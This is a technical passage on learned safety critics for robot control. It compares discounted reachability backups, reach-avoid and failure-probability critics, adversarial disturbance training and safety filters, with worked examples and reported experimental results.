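This is the warning-horizon formula for the failure-probability critic, with $m/(m+f)$ in place of the threshold. With $m = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation of size 0.1 gives 9 steps of warning, and a violation of size 9 gives 229. A designer can lengthen the warning without changing $\gamma$ by assigning a large positive margin to failure, but the value is then no longer a distance.

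Margins that measure physical distance tend to give short warnings, because most violations are shallow when they begin. For example, a robot without brakes that rolls towards a wall at 10 cm per step will hit it from any distance. If its margin stays at $+10$ cm once it has hit the wall, the discounted value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is above zero only in the last 13 steps, when the robot is at most 1.2 metres away. Moving $\gamma$ a hundred times closer to 1, to $0.9999$, extends the warning only about tenfold, to 141 steps.

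### Which way the error runs

The discounted value $V_\gamma$ never exceeds the true value $V$. Since $\max(\ell, V') = V$, applying the discounted backup to $V$ gives $(1-\gamma)\ell + \gamma V$, which is at most $V$ because the current margin can't exceed the worst margin. Raising the next state's value never lowers the target, so each further backup either lowers the result or leaves it unchanged. The sequence converges to $V_\gamma$, so $V_\gamma \le V$.

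A critic that solves the discounted equation exactly will never call a safe state doomed at a threshold of zero. All its mistakes are doomed states that it calls safe. If the worst moment comes at step $N$ and the lowest margin on the way there is $\ell_{\min}$, the shortfall is limited:

$$V - V_\gamma \le (1-\gamma^N)(V-\ell_{\min}).$$

The shortfall can reverse a choice between actions. Suppose one action is certain to lead to failure in 100 steps, with a margin of $-1$ until then, and another keeps the robot safely beside an obstacle forever at a margin of $-0.1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first scores about $-0.27$ and the second $-0.1$, so a recovery policy that minimises the critic's output would choose the action that leads to failure.

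Lowering the threshold recovers some warning time but causes false alarms. In the worked case, a threshold of $-0.5$ extends the warning from 68 steps to 137. With that threshold, the critic also vetoes any state with a margin above $-0.5$, however safe its future is.

Akametalu and colleagues had used a different discount before this one. They noticed that multiplying a future margin by $\gamma^t$ would have an odd effect on safe states, because it pulls a negative margin up towards zero and makes a distant safe moment look more dangerous than a near one. So they first shift the margin by $L$, the largest size it can have, to make it non-negative everywhere. They then discount it and shift it back:

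$$V = -L + \max_t\, \gamma^t(\ell_t + L).$$

With $L = 1$, the worked case again gives $-1+2\gamma^N$, so this discount has the same blind spot. The backups look alike too:

- Fisac and colleagues' backup is equal to $\max\bigl(\ell,\; \gamma V' + (1-\gamma)\ell\bigr)$.
- Akametalu and colleagues' backup is $\max\bigl(\ell,\; \gamma V' - (1-\gamma)L\bigr)$.

The first pulls the next state's value towards the current margin, and the second pulls it towards the safest margin possible anywhere. The second value is therefore never higher than the first. If a distant part of the workspace has a margin of $-10$, then $L$ is at least 10, and in the worked case the warning at $\gamma = 0.99$ shrinks from 68 steps to 9.

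### Reach-avoid critics err towards caution

Some tasks have a goal as well as a failure set. A lunar lander, for instance, must reach its landing zone without hitting the terrain. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, train one critic for both requirements. Let $g$ be a graded distance to the goal, above zero outside it and at or below zero inside. Without discounting, the backup is

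$$V = \max\bigl(\ell,\; \min(g, V')\bigr).$$

The inner minimum is low if the system is in the goal now or can get there from the next state. The outer maximum lets a violation now override any later success. The value is at or below zero exactly when the system can reach the goal without a violation on the way.

The discounted version again adds the possibility of stopping now:

$$V = (1-\gamma)\max(\ell, g) + \gamma\max\bigl(\ell,\; \min(g,V')\bigr).$$

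In Fisac and colleagues' backup, a process that stops before any violation counts as safe, but in the reach-avoid backup, one that stops outside the goal counts as a failure because $g$ is above zero there. The discount therefore raises the value. Hsu and colleagues prove that lowering $\gamma$ can only shrink the set of states that the critic approves, and that this set never includes a state from which the system can't succeed.

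In the mirror image of the worked case, $\ell$ stays at $-1$ throughout, and $g$ is 1 until the system reaches the goal after $N$ steps and $-1$ from then on. The value is $1-2\gamma^N$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the critic rejects a good route if it takes more than 68 steps. If the system faces a certain failure and never reaches the goal, with $g$ fixed at 1, the value is 1 at any distance. The reach-avoid critic therefore detects the failure however far away it is, while the safety-only critic misses it when it is 69 or more steps away.

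Hsu and colleagues note that a system may be able to reach its goal from a state where it can't stay safe forever, so approval covers safety only until the system gets there. A designer who wants permanent safety could choose a goal where the system can stay safely, such as a docking station for a robot.

The guarantee also applies only to the exact solution. Hsu and colleagues tested trained networks and counted a false success when the critic predicted success but its own policy failed. The false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for the lunar lander, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. For the single cars, they therefore used the network only to choose actions, and simulated the resulting trajectory to decide whether a state was safe. This reduced false successes to zero by construction, but requires an accurate simulator.

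### Raising the discount factor during training

A simple way to reduce the discount's error is to start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it towards 1 during training. Hsu and colleagues found that starting as high as 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and left the network unable to learn the value function well. In their schedule, $\gamma$ starts at 0.8, and the gap between $\gamma$ and 1 halves every twentieth of the training run until $\gamma$ reaches a cap of 0.999999. In the worked case with margins of $-1$ and $+1$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.8 to the cap would extend the warning from 3 steps to about 693,000.

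The critic first learns about failures a few steps away, which the backup can pass back quickly, and each increase in $\gamma$ extends what it has already learned. A safety-only critic therefore counts more states as doomed as training goes on. It is most permissive early in training, which matters if the agent already relies on it to veto actions. A reach-avoid critic, by contrast, is most cautious early on.

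The final value of $\gamma$ sets the critic's horizon after the schedule ends. In the worked case, a critic whose schedule ends at 0.99 still gives 68 steps of warning, however carefully the designer raised $\gamma$.

### Discounts that keep the sign

It is also possible to discount the margin directly, as Akametalu and colleagues decided not to do:

$$V = \max_t\, \gamma^t \ell_t, \qquad\text{with the backup}\qquad V = \max(\ell, \gamma V').$$

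Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ changes a margin's size but not its sign, so the value is above zero exactly when some future margin is. In the worked case the value is $\gamma^N$, which stays positive at any distance. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, start from a continuous-time version of this value that Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021. They prove that its backup is a contraction whose only fixed point is the intended value. Like the travel-cost sum, the value keeps the zero boundary in the right place at any discount rate.

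The drawback is that every state from which the robot stays safe forever has a value of zero, whether the robot keeps well clear of obstacles or passes close to them. For example, if a robot stays at a margin of $-1$ forever, its discounted margins are $-1$, $-\gamma$, $-\gamma^2$ and so on. These rise towards zero without reaching it, so the value is zero. The test for danger must therefore be "above zero", since "at or above zero" would flag every state.

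A trained critic has to distinguish this flat zero from $\gamma^N$, which is tiny for a distant failure. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 can hide any failure more than 458 steps away. As with the travel cost, a small positive threshold would absorb such errors but would again limit how far ahead the critic can warn. If the margin is 1 in the failure set and negative elsewhere, doomed states get exactly the score that a discounted failure-probability critic would give them in a deterministic system. The designer loses the information about how safe a safe state is.

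El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer around a disc. The learned boundary between safe and doomed states matched well with one computed numerically without discounting, even though $\gamma$ was only about 0.951 per step. But with the speed, turning circle and disc size they used, a doomed car hits the disc within about a second, or ten steps, so the test gives little evidence about distant failures. They also leave open whether training with a neural network always converges, because fitting the network adds errors that the contraction proof doesn't cover.

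The flattening is milder over a limited horizon. With 500 steps to go and $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot at a constant margin of $-1$ scores $-0.0066$ instead of zero. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) treats the discount as optional. Its training works over a bounded horizon, so the undiscounted value can spread backwards without diverging. When the paper multiplies margins by $\gamma^t$, it does so to give a denser training signal and to reward reaching a goal sooner.

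### Looking many steps ahead at once

A one-step backup moves news of a failure back by one step per update. Chen and colleagues' method, λ-Reachability, instead takes the largest margin over a stretch of recorded steps. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random number of steps $n$, where each further step has probability $\lambda$. The average is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 steps at $\lambda = 0.99$.
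2. Find the largest margin in the next $n$ recorded steps, counting the current one.
3. With probability $\delta^n$, also include the critic's own value for the state where the stretch ends. Otherwise, ignore it.
4. Use the maximum as the training target.

The backup is a contraction because the critic's own value only sometimes enters the target. The gap between two value functions shrinks by a factor of

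$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^n] = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta},$$

which is about 0.50 at the paper's main setting of $\lambda = \delta = 0.99$. The one-step discounted backup with $\gamma = 0.99$ shrinks it by only 0.99. Chen and colleagues also prove that the solution never exceeds the true value and approaches it as $\lambda$ goes to 1, even if $\delta$ stays fixed. With Fisac and colleagues' discount, by contrast, moving $\gamma$ towards 1 improves accuracy but weakens the contraction.

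At settings below 1, λ-Reachability still has a blind spot. In the worked case with $\lambda = \delta = 0.99$, its value is

$$V = -1 + 2(0.99)^N(1+0.01N),$$

which falls below zero at 167 steps instead of 69.

Chen and colleagues start their critics at a low value to stop overestimates from spreading through the maximum. They also train two critics and use the lower score in the target, whereas *Recovery RL* uses the higher.

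Their tests used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. It walked on flat ground, on slopes and stairs, or on flat ground while balls flew at it. The walking policy was already trained, and the critic only had to predict its future. Two of the measures bear directly on early warning:

- **Warning time used** is the time between the critic's first alarm and the failure, as a share of the longest warning possible in that recording.
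- **Missed danger** is the share of doomed states that the critic calls safe. The paper calls this the false positive rate, where "positive" means safe.

The baseline was Fisac and colleagues' discounted backup, with $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99.

| Setting | Warning time used, λ-Reachability | Warning time used, baseline | Missed danger, λ-Reachability | Missed danger, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
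| Simulation, flat ground | 100.0% | 22.1% | 0.2% | 49.3% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 97.9% | 21.9% | 6.5% | 59.7% |
| Simulation, flying balls | 99.4% | 22.6% | 6.1% | 60.5% |
| Physical robot, flat ground | 80.9% | 62.1% | 20.3% | 45.2% |
| Physical robot, flying balls | 73.6% | 13.5% | 30.5% | 72.2% |

A critic trained directly on the worst margin in each complete recording missed 0.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of doomed states in the three simulated settings, so λ-Reachability came close to the best result the data allowed. The table has no column for false alarms, so a critic that always predicted danger would score perfectly on both measures. But it would do badly on the paper's third measure, the squared error of the predicted margin. λ-Reachability had a lower squared error than the baseline in all five settings. On flat ground in simulation, for example, its error was 0.09 and the baseline's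 was 1.04.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the baseline's discount and how much from slow learning. Chen and colleagues also ran their method with $\lambda = 0$, where $n$ is always 1, and it missed 47.4% of doomed states on flat ground, about as many as the baseline. The average target in this setting is $(1-\delta)\ell+\delta\max(\ell,V')$, which is the discounted backup with $\delta$ as the discount factor, although they describe it as the one-step backup without a discount. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the two explanations.

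The small training budget suggests that slow learning contributed to the gap. In simulation, training lasted only 2,000 steps. The next-step values came from a delayed copy of the network, which moved 5% of the way towards the current network every ten steps. A one-step backup therefore had little time to carry a warning back to much earlier states, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Training for the physical robot was five times longer, but λ-Reachability had training terms that the baseline lacked, including one that directly penalised errors in the sign. The paper lists a single random seed for training.

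A longer lookahead wasn't always better on the physical robot. On flat ground, $\lambda = 0.5$, which averages only two steps of lookahead, gave the best warning time (84.3%) and the fewest missed dangers (18.8%). Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor readings make the robot's distant future hard to predict, whereas a ball's flight is smooth. They recommend an average lookahead similar to the usual time to failure.

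### A backup with only two values

Castellano and colleagues drop the discount and the graded margin altogether. Their critic $b$ outputs 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", and with $c$ as the failure indicator its backup is

$$b(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

An action is unsafe if the current state is a failure, or if every action in the next state is unsafe. When values are 0 or 1, this rule is the max backup with the failure indicator in place of the margin, and it is called the binary Bellman equation. The equation has several solutions, but any mistakes they make are in labeling safe actions unsafe.

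The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a finite set of actions. Take any solution and let $C$ be the set of states that have at least one action scored 0. Either $C$ is empty, which is the false solution that marks everything unsafe, or three things hold:

- From any state in $C$, the system can stay in $C$ forever without failing.
- Any policy that avoids actions scored 1 keeps the system in $C$.
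- The system can't enter $C$ from outside.

To prove safety, suppose an action taken from a state in $C$ scores 0. Both terms of the backup must then be 0. The current state is therefore not a failure, and the next state has an action scored 0, so it is in $C$ too. Repeating the argument shows that always choosing an action scored 0 avoids failure forever. For the third property, suppose an action led from a non-failure state outside $C$ into $C$. The backup would give that action a score of 0, so the original state would be in $C$, which is a contradiction.

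In a warehouse with two unconnected fenced areas, where a robot can stand safely in either, the equation has four solutions: both areas are safe, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The last three are wrong, but none marks a doomed state as safe. If a one-way door led from the first area to the second, the critic could no longer mark only the second as safe, because the robot could enter it from the first.

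A discounted reachability critic has one solution, which can mark doomed states as safe, while the binary critic has many solutions that at worst approve too little. This protection depends on training, because a network that only approximately satisfies the equation isn't a solution. Castellano and colleagues train their network as a classifier until it predicts every label in the data correctly. They then recompute the labels from the updated network and repeat until nothing changes. This checks consistency only on the recorded transitions. In their experiments, adding known safe states kept training from reaching the solution that marks every state unsafe, but there is no proof that it always will.

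The experiments used a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep from falling past the horizontal. The motor had five torque settings, the known safe data came from a small grid of states near upright, and episodes lasted up to 200 steps. The baseline was Fisac and colleagues' critic, with $\gamma = 0.9999$ and the angle past the horizontal as its margin. Each method ran with five random seeds.

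After training, Castellano and colleagues chose the pendulum's actions at random from those each critic allowed. This is a demanding test, because one wrongly approved action can end in a fall. They also measured how much freedom each critic left, using the entropy of the choices, which is higher when more actions are available. The binary critic, with its threshold fixed at one half, kept almost every episode safe and left a wide choice of actions. The reachability critic was fully safe only at the strictest thresholds they tried, where it left less choice. The binary method also had far fewer falls during training.

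The discount can't explain much of this difference. For a failure within 200 steps at $\gamma = 0.9999$, the bound given earlier limits the shortfall to 2% of the range of margins, or a few hundredths of a radian. Errors in the trained network probably mattered more, since a discount factor so close to 1 makes the contraction very weak. The binary method also had a set of known safe states to learn from. In the listed settings, the two methods have different exploration schedules, which could account for some of the falls during training.

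## What the critic assumes about chance and later actions

A reachability critic's threshold of zero separates doomed states from safe ones only if each action has one possible outcome. On a wet floor, the same command can leave a robot in several states, and in each the robot can take several actions. The designer must therefore choose how each backup combines the possible next states and which next action it assumes. Changing either choice can turn a veto into an approval, even if the prediction target, discount factor and threshold stay the same.

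### Averages and worst cases

One way to extend the max backup is to average the next values, and another is to take the worst of them:

$$V = \max\bigl(\ell,\; \mathbb{E}[V']\bigr) \qquad\text{or}\qquad V = \max\bigl(\ell,\; \max_{s'} V(s')\bigr).$$

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of a violation with margin $+1$ and a 90% chance of a safe outcome with margin $-1$. The average margin is $-0.8$, so the action passes at a threshold of zero. If the designer scores the same violation as $+10$, the average rises to $+0.1$ and the critic rejects the action, even though the robot and its chance of a violation are the same.

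| Chance of failure | Margin if it fails | Margin if it doesn't | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | −1 | −0.8, allow | +1, veto |
| 10% | +10 | −1 | +0.1, veto | +10, veto |
| 10% | +10 | −10 | −8, allow | +10, veto |
| 0.01% | +1 | −1 | −0.9998, allow | +1, veto |

If the margin is $-m$ in every safe state and $+f$ after a failure, and the failure is absorbing, an action with failure probability $p$ scores $-m + (m+f)\,p$. This is above zero when

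$$p > \frac{m}{m+f}.$$

If a safe outcome has a margin of $-1$ and a failure has a margin of $+1$, a threshold of zero on the average margin allows a failure probability of up to 50%. Raising the failure margin to $+10$ lowers that limit to 9.1%. When the margin can take only two values, the averaged critic is a failure-probability critic on a different scale, and the designer sets the allowed probability by choosing the margin for failure.

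Real margins vary from state to state, so there is no fixed conversion to a probability. If a failure scores $+1$, the critic rates a state as safe up to a 50% risk of failure when the alternative is to end up at $-1$, but up to a 91% risk when the alternative is $-10$. The further from danger the robot ends up when it doesn't fail, the higher the risk can be in a state the critic rates as safe. Stretching part of the margin's scale can therefore move the zero boundary even without discounting, which can't happen in a deterministic system.

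The averaged value also differs from the average worst margin. Suppose a robot is passing close to a shelf at a margin of $-0.2$. One step later it will be in the open at $-1$, and on the step after that it has a 10% chance of a crash at $+1$ and otherwise stays at $-1$. Its worst margin is $+1$ in 10% of futures and $-0.2$ in the rest, an average of $-0.08$. The backup gives the open floor a value of $-0.8$ and the shelf a value of $\max(-0.2, -0.8) = -0.2$, which is the value the shelf would have if no crash were possible.

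A critic can end up predicting an average even if its designers didn't choose one. A network trained on squared error learns the average of its targets, so if each target uses one recorded next state, the network averages over the recorded outcomes. It averages $\max(\ell, V')$, which gives a value never lower than the maximum of $\ell$ and the average of $V'$. The two are equal in all the examples above.

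With the worst-case backup, a value at or below zero guarantees that no possible outcome leads to a violation, provided the agent takes the actions the backup assumes. Without discounting, rescaling the margin doesn't affect this guarantee. But a one-in-10,000 outcome counts as much as a certain one. If the noise follows a bell curve, no disturbance is strictly impossible, so the critic may have to reject every action. The designer therefore has to limit the disturbances the backup considers, for example by setting the strongest push the robot must withstand, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything stronger.

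### Training against an adversary

With a disturbance $d$ in the dynamics $s' = f(s,a,d)$, the worst-case backup becomes

$$V(s) = \max\bigl(\ell(s),\; \min_a \max_d V(f(s,a,d))\bigr).$$

The order of the minimum and maximum matters. Suppose a robot on a beam must lean left or right, and falls only if a gust pushes it the way it leans. The backup above cautiously assumes that the disturbance is chosen after the action, so the gust always matches the lean and the robot always falls. If the robot could choose its lean after the gust instead, it would always stay up.

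Designers can't test a neural network against every disturbance, so they train a second policy to find the harmful ones. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use a critic that takes the disturbance as a third input. A control policy learns to lower the critic's score while a disturbance policy learns to raise it. The critic requires only a simulator that accepts an action and a disturbance, not a formula for the dynamics.

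Oh and colleagues tested two ways of using such a critic on a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. A least-restrictive filter intervenes only when the worst-case score would rise above zero. Their own filter also limits how much of its remaining safety margin the robot may lose in one step. For instance, if the limit were a tenth, a robot at a value of $-1$ could only take actions that score at most $-0.9$. Against the learned disturbance policy, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter, in 38% with the least-restrictive filter, and in 16% with no filter.

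If the values and fallback policy were exact, both filters would keep the robot safe when starting from any state where safety is possible. The least-restrictive filter's failures therefore suggest errors in the learned values or fallback policy. These errors matter most for a filter that waits until the boundary to intervene.

An adversary also makes training less stable. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that the controller and the disturbance policy can oscillate as each keeps adapting to the other. It describes how ISAACS, an adversarial training method from 2023, counters this by updating the disturbance policy and the critic more often than the controller, so that the controller faces an opponent that has had time to adapt. ISAACS also keeps a leaderboard of past opponents, because a controller trained only against the latest one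 may lose its defence against earlier attacks. Even with these measures, the learned critic will underestimate the danger if the adversary misses the worst disturbances. For example, if the disturbance policy never finds the push that topples the robot, the critic's worst case leaves that push out.

A critic doesn't necessarily learn the worst case just because a paper's equations include it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines its backup with the worst disturbance, but trains the critic on Fisac and colleagues' discounted target, with the next state taken from a recording. The training doesn't use an adversary or search over disturbances. If a slippery patch throws the car sideways in one of ten similar recordings, the squared-error loss averages that outcome with the other nine.

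The recordings came from more than 300 emergency manoeuvres by five professional test drivers. The margin combined the distance to an obstacle with the stability of the car. Jiang and colleagues then trained a steering policy in simulation to avoid an obstacle on a slippery road, using the critic's positive values as a cost. Over ten random seeds, the policy always avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane. When the cost used only the current margin, the policy still never hit the obstacle but completed the manoeuvre in only 70% of runs.

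The experiments also included a real car driving at about 15 metres per second on a low-grip surface. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second with the learned policy and 1.24 with a conventional planner and controller. These results support looking ahead instead of using the current margin, but the experiments didn't test protection against the worst disturbance.

### When an average gives a valid bound

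An averaged max can give a bound on a probability if the designer fixes the margins for that purpose. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, do this for reach-avoid tasks and call the result a reach-avoid probability certificate. The margin $\ell$ is $+M$ in the failure set and $-M$ everywhere else. The goal signal $g$ is $-M$ at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a fixed policy, the backup is

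$$V = \max\bigl(\ell,\; \min(g,\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V'])\bigr).$$

If the value is negative, then

$$P(\text{success}) \ge -\frac{V}{M}.$$

To see why, let $T$ be the number of steps to the goal and let $U = -M\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, where unsuccessful futures contribute zero. At the goal and in ordinary states, $U$ satisfies the backup exactly. In the failure set, $U$ is 0 while the backup gives $+M$. Applying the backup to $U$ therefore never lowers it, and repeated backups converge to $V$, so $V \ge U$. Therefore $-V/M \le \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, which is at most the probability of success.

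The bound is conservative because the value is discounted and because failures count as $+M$ instead of zero, which cancels some of the successes. Suppose the next step leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a failure with probability 0.1. With $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is $0.99 \times (-0.9 + 0.1) = -0.792$, so the certified lower bound on the success rate is 79.2%, while the true rate is 90%. Discounting accounts for less than one percentage point of this gap, and the way failures are counted accounts for the rest.

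On long routes, discounting matters far more. A route that is certain to succeed in 100 steps gets a certificate of only 37%. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average discount over successful runs:

$$\hat{p} = -\frac{V}{M\,\phi}, \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T \mid \text{success}\right].$$

For the 100-step route, $\phi$ is also 0.37 and the corrected figure is 100%. For the one-step gamble, the corrected figure is 80%, because the correction removes only the effect of discounting.

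Pan and colleagues don't treat the corrected figure as a certified bound. By the argument above, it would be a lower bound if $V$ and $\phi$ were exact, because $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ over successful futures equals $\phi$ times the probability of success. But they estimate $\phi$ with a network trained on successful runs, and an estimate that is too low inflates the result. For example, a route might reach the goal in 100 steps with probability 0.6 and otherwise wander forever without failing. If the network estimates $\phi$ as 0.25 instead of 0.37, the corrected figure is 0.88.

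On FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice, the correction brought the estimates closer to the true probabilities. On larger tasks, it let the agent reach its goal at lower cost. Another experiment kept the correction but replaced the backup with one that predicts only the discounted chance of success. With the same amount of training, the rate of reaching the goal fell from 94% to 32% for a simulated hopping robot and from 88% to 47% for a simulated aircraft. The paper attributes the drop to sparse feedback, because the simpler backup gives no signal until the agent reaches the goal.

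The required probability in these runs was 0.5, so it clearly didn't set the hopper's actual success rate. It worked more as a tuning weight. Any requirement from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate extra cost, but from 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply with little further gain.

### Will failure happen, or can it still be avoided?

The critic predicts the future under whichever policy chooses the next action in the backup. Suppose an action takes a robot to a junction with three options, and the run ends after it takes one. The veto threshold is 0.1.

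| Option at the junction | Chance that the task policy picks it | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 80% | 100% |
| Swerve | 15% | 8% |
| Brake | 5% | 0% |

An undiscounted failure-probability critic can give the action that leads to the junction three different scores:

| Policy the critic evaluates | Next action in the training target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The current task policy | drawn from the task policy | 0.81 |
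| The vetoed policy | drawn from the task policy after removing actions above the threshold | 0.06 |
| The safest available policy | the action with the lowest score | 0 |

A critic of the current policy or the vetoed policy predicts whether failure will happen, while a critic of the safest policy predicts whether failure can still be avoided.

If software will veto the acceleration, the score of 0.81 describes behavior that will never happen, and acting on it would keep the robot away from a harmless junction. But if nothing will stop the robot from accelerating, the score of 0 is useless as a warning, because the robot could brake but probably won't. A critic of the safest policy should therefore be used in a system that can carry out the escape the critic assumes.

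The safest policy is also the hardest to evaluate. Taking the lowest of many estimated scores tends to select one that is too low. If ten actions all have a true score of 0.5 and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate is about 0.35 on average. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the software can't compare them all, so a second network has to propose the safest one. If that network fails to find the only action that would prevent a failure, the critic scores the failure as unavoidable.

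Jiang and colleagues set a state's value between the average and the safest score of its recorded actions, because their recordings contain only what the drivers did. They fit the value to those scores, giving actions safer than the fitted value four times the weight of riskier ones. If half the recorded actions in a state score $-1$ and half score $+1$, the average is 0 and the fitted value is $-0.6$. If only a tenth score $-1$, the fitted value is about $+0.38$, so the state counts as doomed even though some drivers escaped the danger.

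### What old data does to the score

Srinivasan and colleagues trained their critic on recent runs by the vetoed policy because older, reckless runs would have made it too pessimistic. Their training target uses the recorded next action, so the critic learns the risk under whichever policies produced the recordings. Suppose an early policy crashed after 60% of its arrivals at a bend, while the vetoed policy crashes after 2%. If each supplies half the data, an action that leads to the bend scores 0.31, which is correct for the mixture but far above the vetoed policy's own risk of 0.02. A threshold of 0.1 would then rule out the action, even though it would be allowed if the critic were scoring the vetoed policy alone.

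The critic needs examples of dangerous actions, but it also needs the actions that follow them to be typical of a careful agent.

A designer can keep the old transitions, rather than rely on recent runs, by replacing the recorded next action with one drawn from the policy under evaluation. The backup then no longer depends on the reckless driver's next action. But the critic must evaluate actions that may never occur in the data, where its estimates are least reliable.

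### Small risks that add up

A critic of the safest policy can approve every step of a plan that almost certainly fails. Suppose a warehouse robot can cross a forklift lane, with a 5% chance of a collision each time, or wait in complete safety. The critic scores each crossing at 0.05, because the robot could wait forever afterwards. This passes a threshold of 0.1, so the robot crosses, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Over 50 crossings, the chance of at least one collision is

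$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

Each score correctly gives the risk if the agent acts cautiously afterward, but the agent never does. Keeping the total risk over 50 crossings at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.1% per crossing.

A critic of the policy that actually runs would count the later crossings. If the robot is going to cross 50 times, the first crossing scores 0.92 and the critic vetoes it. But once the veto has stopped the policy from crossing, a single crossing scores 0.05 again and becomes acceptable. Lee and colleagues found this cycle with the pit and the goal. Brahmanage and Kumar's method avoids it by adding the remaining budget to the state, so the robot can cross a few times and then has to stop.

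The problem disappears if the threshold allows no risk. In a deterministic system, or with a worst-case backup, an action that passes a threshold of zero leaves the robot in a state where it can still avoid failure forever. The same is true after the next approved action, so risk doesn't accumulate. Critics that evaluate the safest policy therefore suit reachability analysis but work poorly with a threshold that allows a small probability of failure at every step.

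### FAITH, a critic of the safest policy

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) assume a deterministic system and evaluate the safest available policy. Their critic uses Fisac and colleagues' discounted backup. The next action comes from a "backup actor", a network trained to find the action with the lowest score. The backup actor also controls the robot during some training runs, so the critic also trains on the outcomes of actual escape attempts.

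A separate network, the filter, adjusts each action the task policy proposes. Its training loss is

$$\|a - a_{\text{task}}\|^2 + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; Q(s,a) + \delta\bigr),$$

where $\delta$ is a safety buffer and $\lambda$ is a large weight. When the proposed action is safe enough, the ideal filter leaves it alone. When it isn't, the filter looks for a nearby action that is.

If no action passes, the same loss steers the filter toward the least harmful one. If $D$ is the largest distance between two actions, switching to the lowest-scoring action can increase the loss's first term by at most $D^2$, so the filter's choice scores at most $D^2/\lambda$ above the lowest available score. For a single motor command between $-1$ and 1 and $\lambda = 100$, the filter comes within 0.04 of the lowest predicted worst margin. A failure-probability critic would be less useful here, because once failure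 is certain, its score no longer reflects how severe the failure will be.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested a humanoid robot that had to keep every part of its body out of areas representing people. They ran 4,096 episodes for each method. The comparison filter, a control barrier function, used a simplified model of the robot's motion.

| Task and method | Safe episodes | Average reward |
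|---|---|---|
| Walking, no filter | 80.4% | 2,428 |
| Walking, best barrier filter at equal safety | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Walking, FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Recovering from a push, no filter | 21.5% | 123 |
| Recovering from a push, safest barrier filter | 84.5% | 116 |
| Recovering from a push, FAITH | 85.5% | 80 |

The robot learned to fall away from the person after a hard push instead of trying to stay upright. Falling reduced its reward but didn't count as a violation in this experiment. The push came at the start of each episode, so the task tested how the robot responded to a disturbance, not how well it could prepare for one. Zhang and colleagues also showed both behaviours on a physical robot but collected no safety statistics there.

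Their smaller experiments show how much a critic of the safest policy depends on suitable data. In a simulated task where a car drives in a circle, the full method was safe in every test episode, but only 97.7% of episodes were safe without the runs controlled by the backup actor. On a simple task in which a point mass has to brake in time, leaving out those runs reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 83.9%, with large differences between the three training runs. The filter also matters, since cutting the maximum $\lambda$ to a quarter of its normal value left almost no episodes safe on the braking task.

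### A critic of the policy that seeks the reward

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, by Rao and colleagues, trains one policy for both reward and safety, with a safety critic that evaluates this policy as it currently stands. The method combines both ways of handling chance. An adversary picks the worst disturbance $d$, and the backup averages over any randomness that remains. With its sign flipped, the backup is

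$$Q(s,a,d) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell + \gamma\max\bigl(\ell,\; \mathbb{E}[Q(s',a',d')]\bigr),$$

where $a'$ and $d'$ are the next choices of the current policy and its adversary.

A second critic estimates expected future reward, and at each step the safety critic caps that estimate at $-Q$, the predicted distance from a violation. In an unsafe state $-Q$ is negative, so the capped value is negative however high the expected reward. The policy picks the actions with the highest capped value and needs no separate filter when it runs.

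The cap compares metres or degrees with units of reward, so Rao and colleagues multiply the margin by a scale $K$. Suppose a state has a safety value of $Q = -0.2$ before scaling and promises a reward of 50. With $K = 1$ the cap is 0.2, and the state looks almost worthless although it is safe. With $K = 1{,}000$ the cap is 200 and has no effect. The paper proves that a scale of

$$K = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta_\Omega}$$

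is large enough, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\delta_\Omega$ is the smallest safety value, with its sign flipped, that any policy in the theorem's safe class can have. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta_\Omega = 0.01$, that is 10,100 times the largest reward.

An exact calculation shows how much the scale matters. Rao and colleagues divided a braking task into 60,379 states and computed how far each method fell short of the best safe reward. The comparison method computed the task values ignoring safety, then removed every action that a critic of the safest policy scored as unsafe.

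| Method | Average shortfall in reward |
|---|---|
| Task values with unsafe actions removed | 0.30 |
| Joint method, $K = 20{,}000$ | 0 |
| Joint method, $K = 10{,}000$ | 0.54 |
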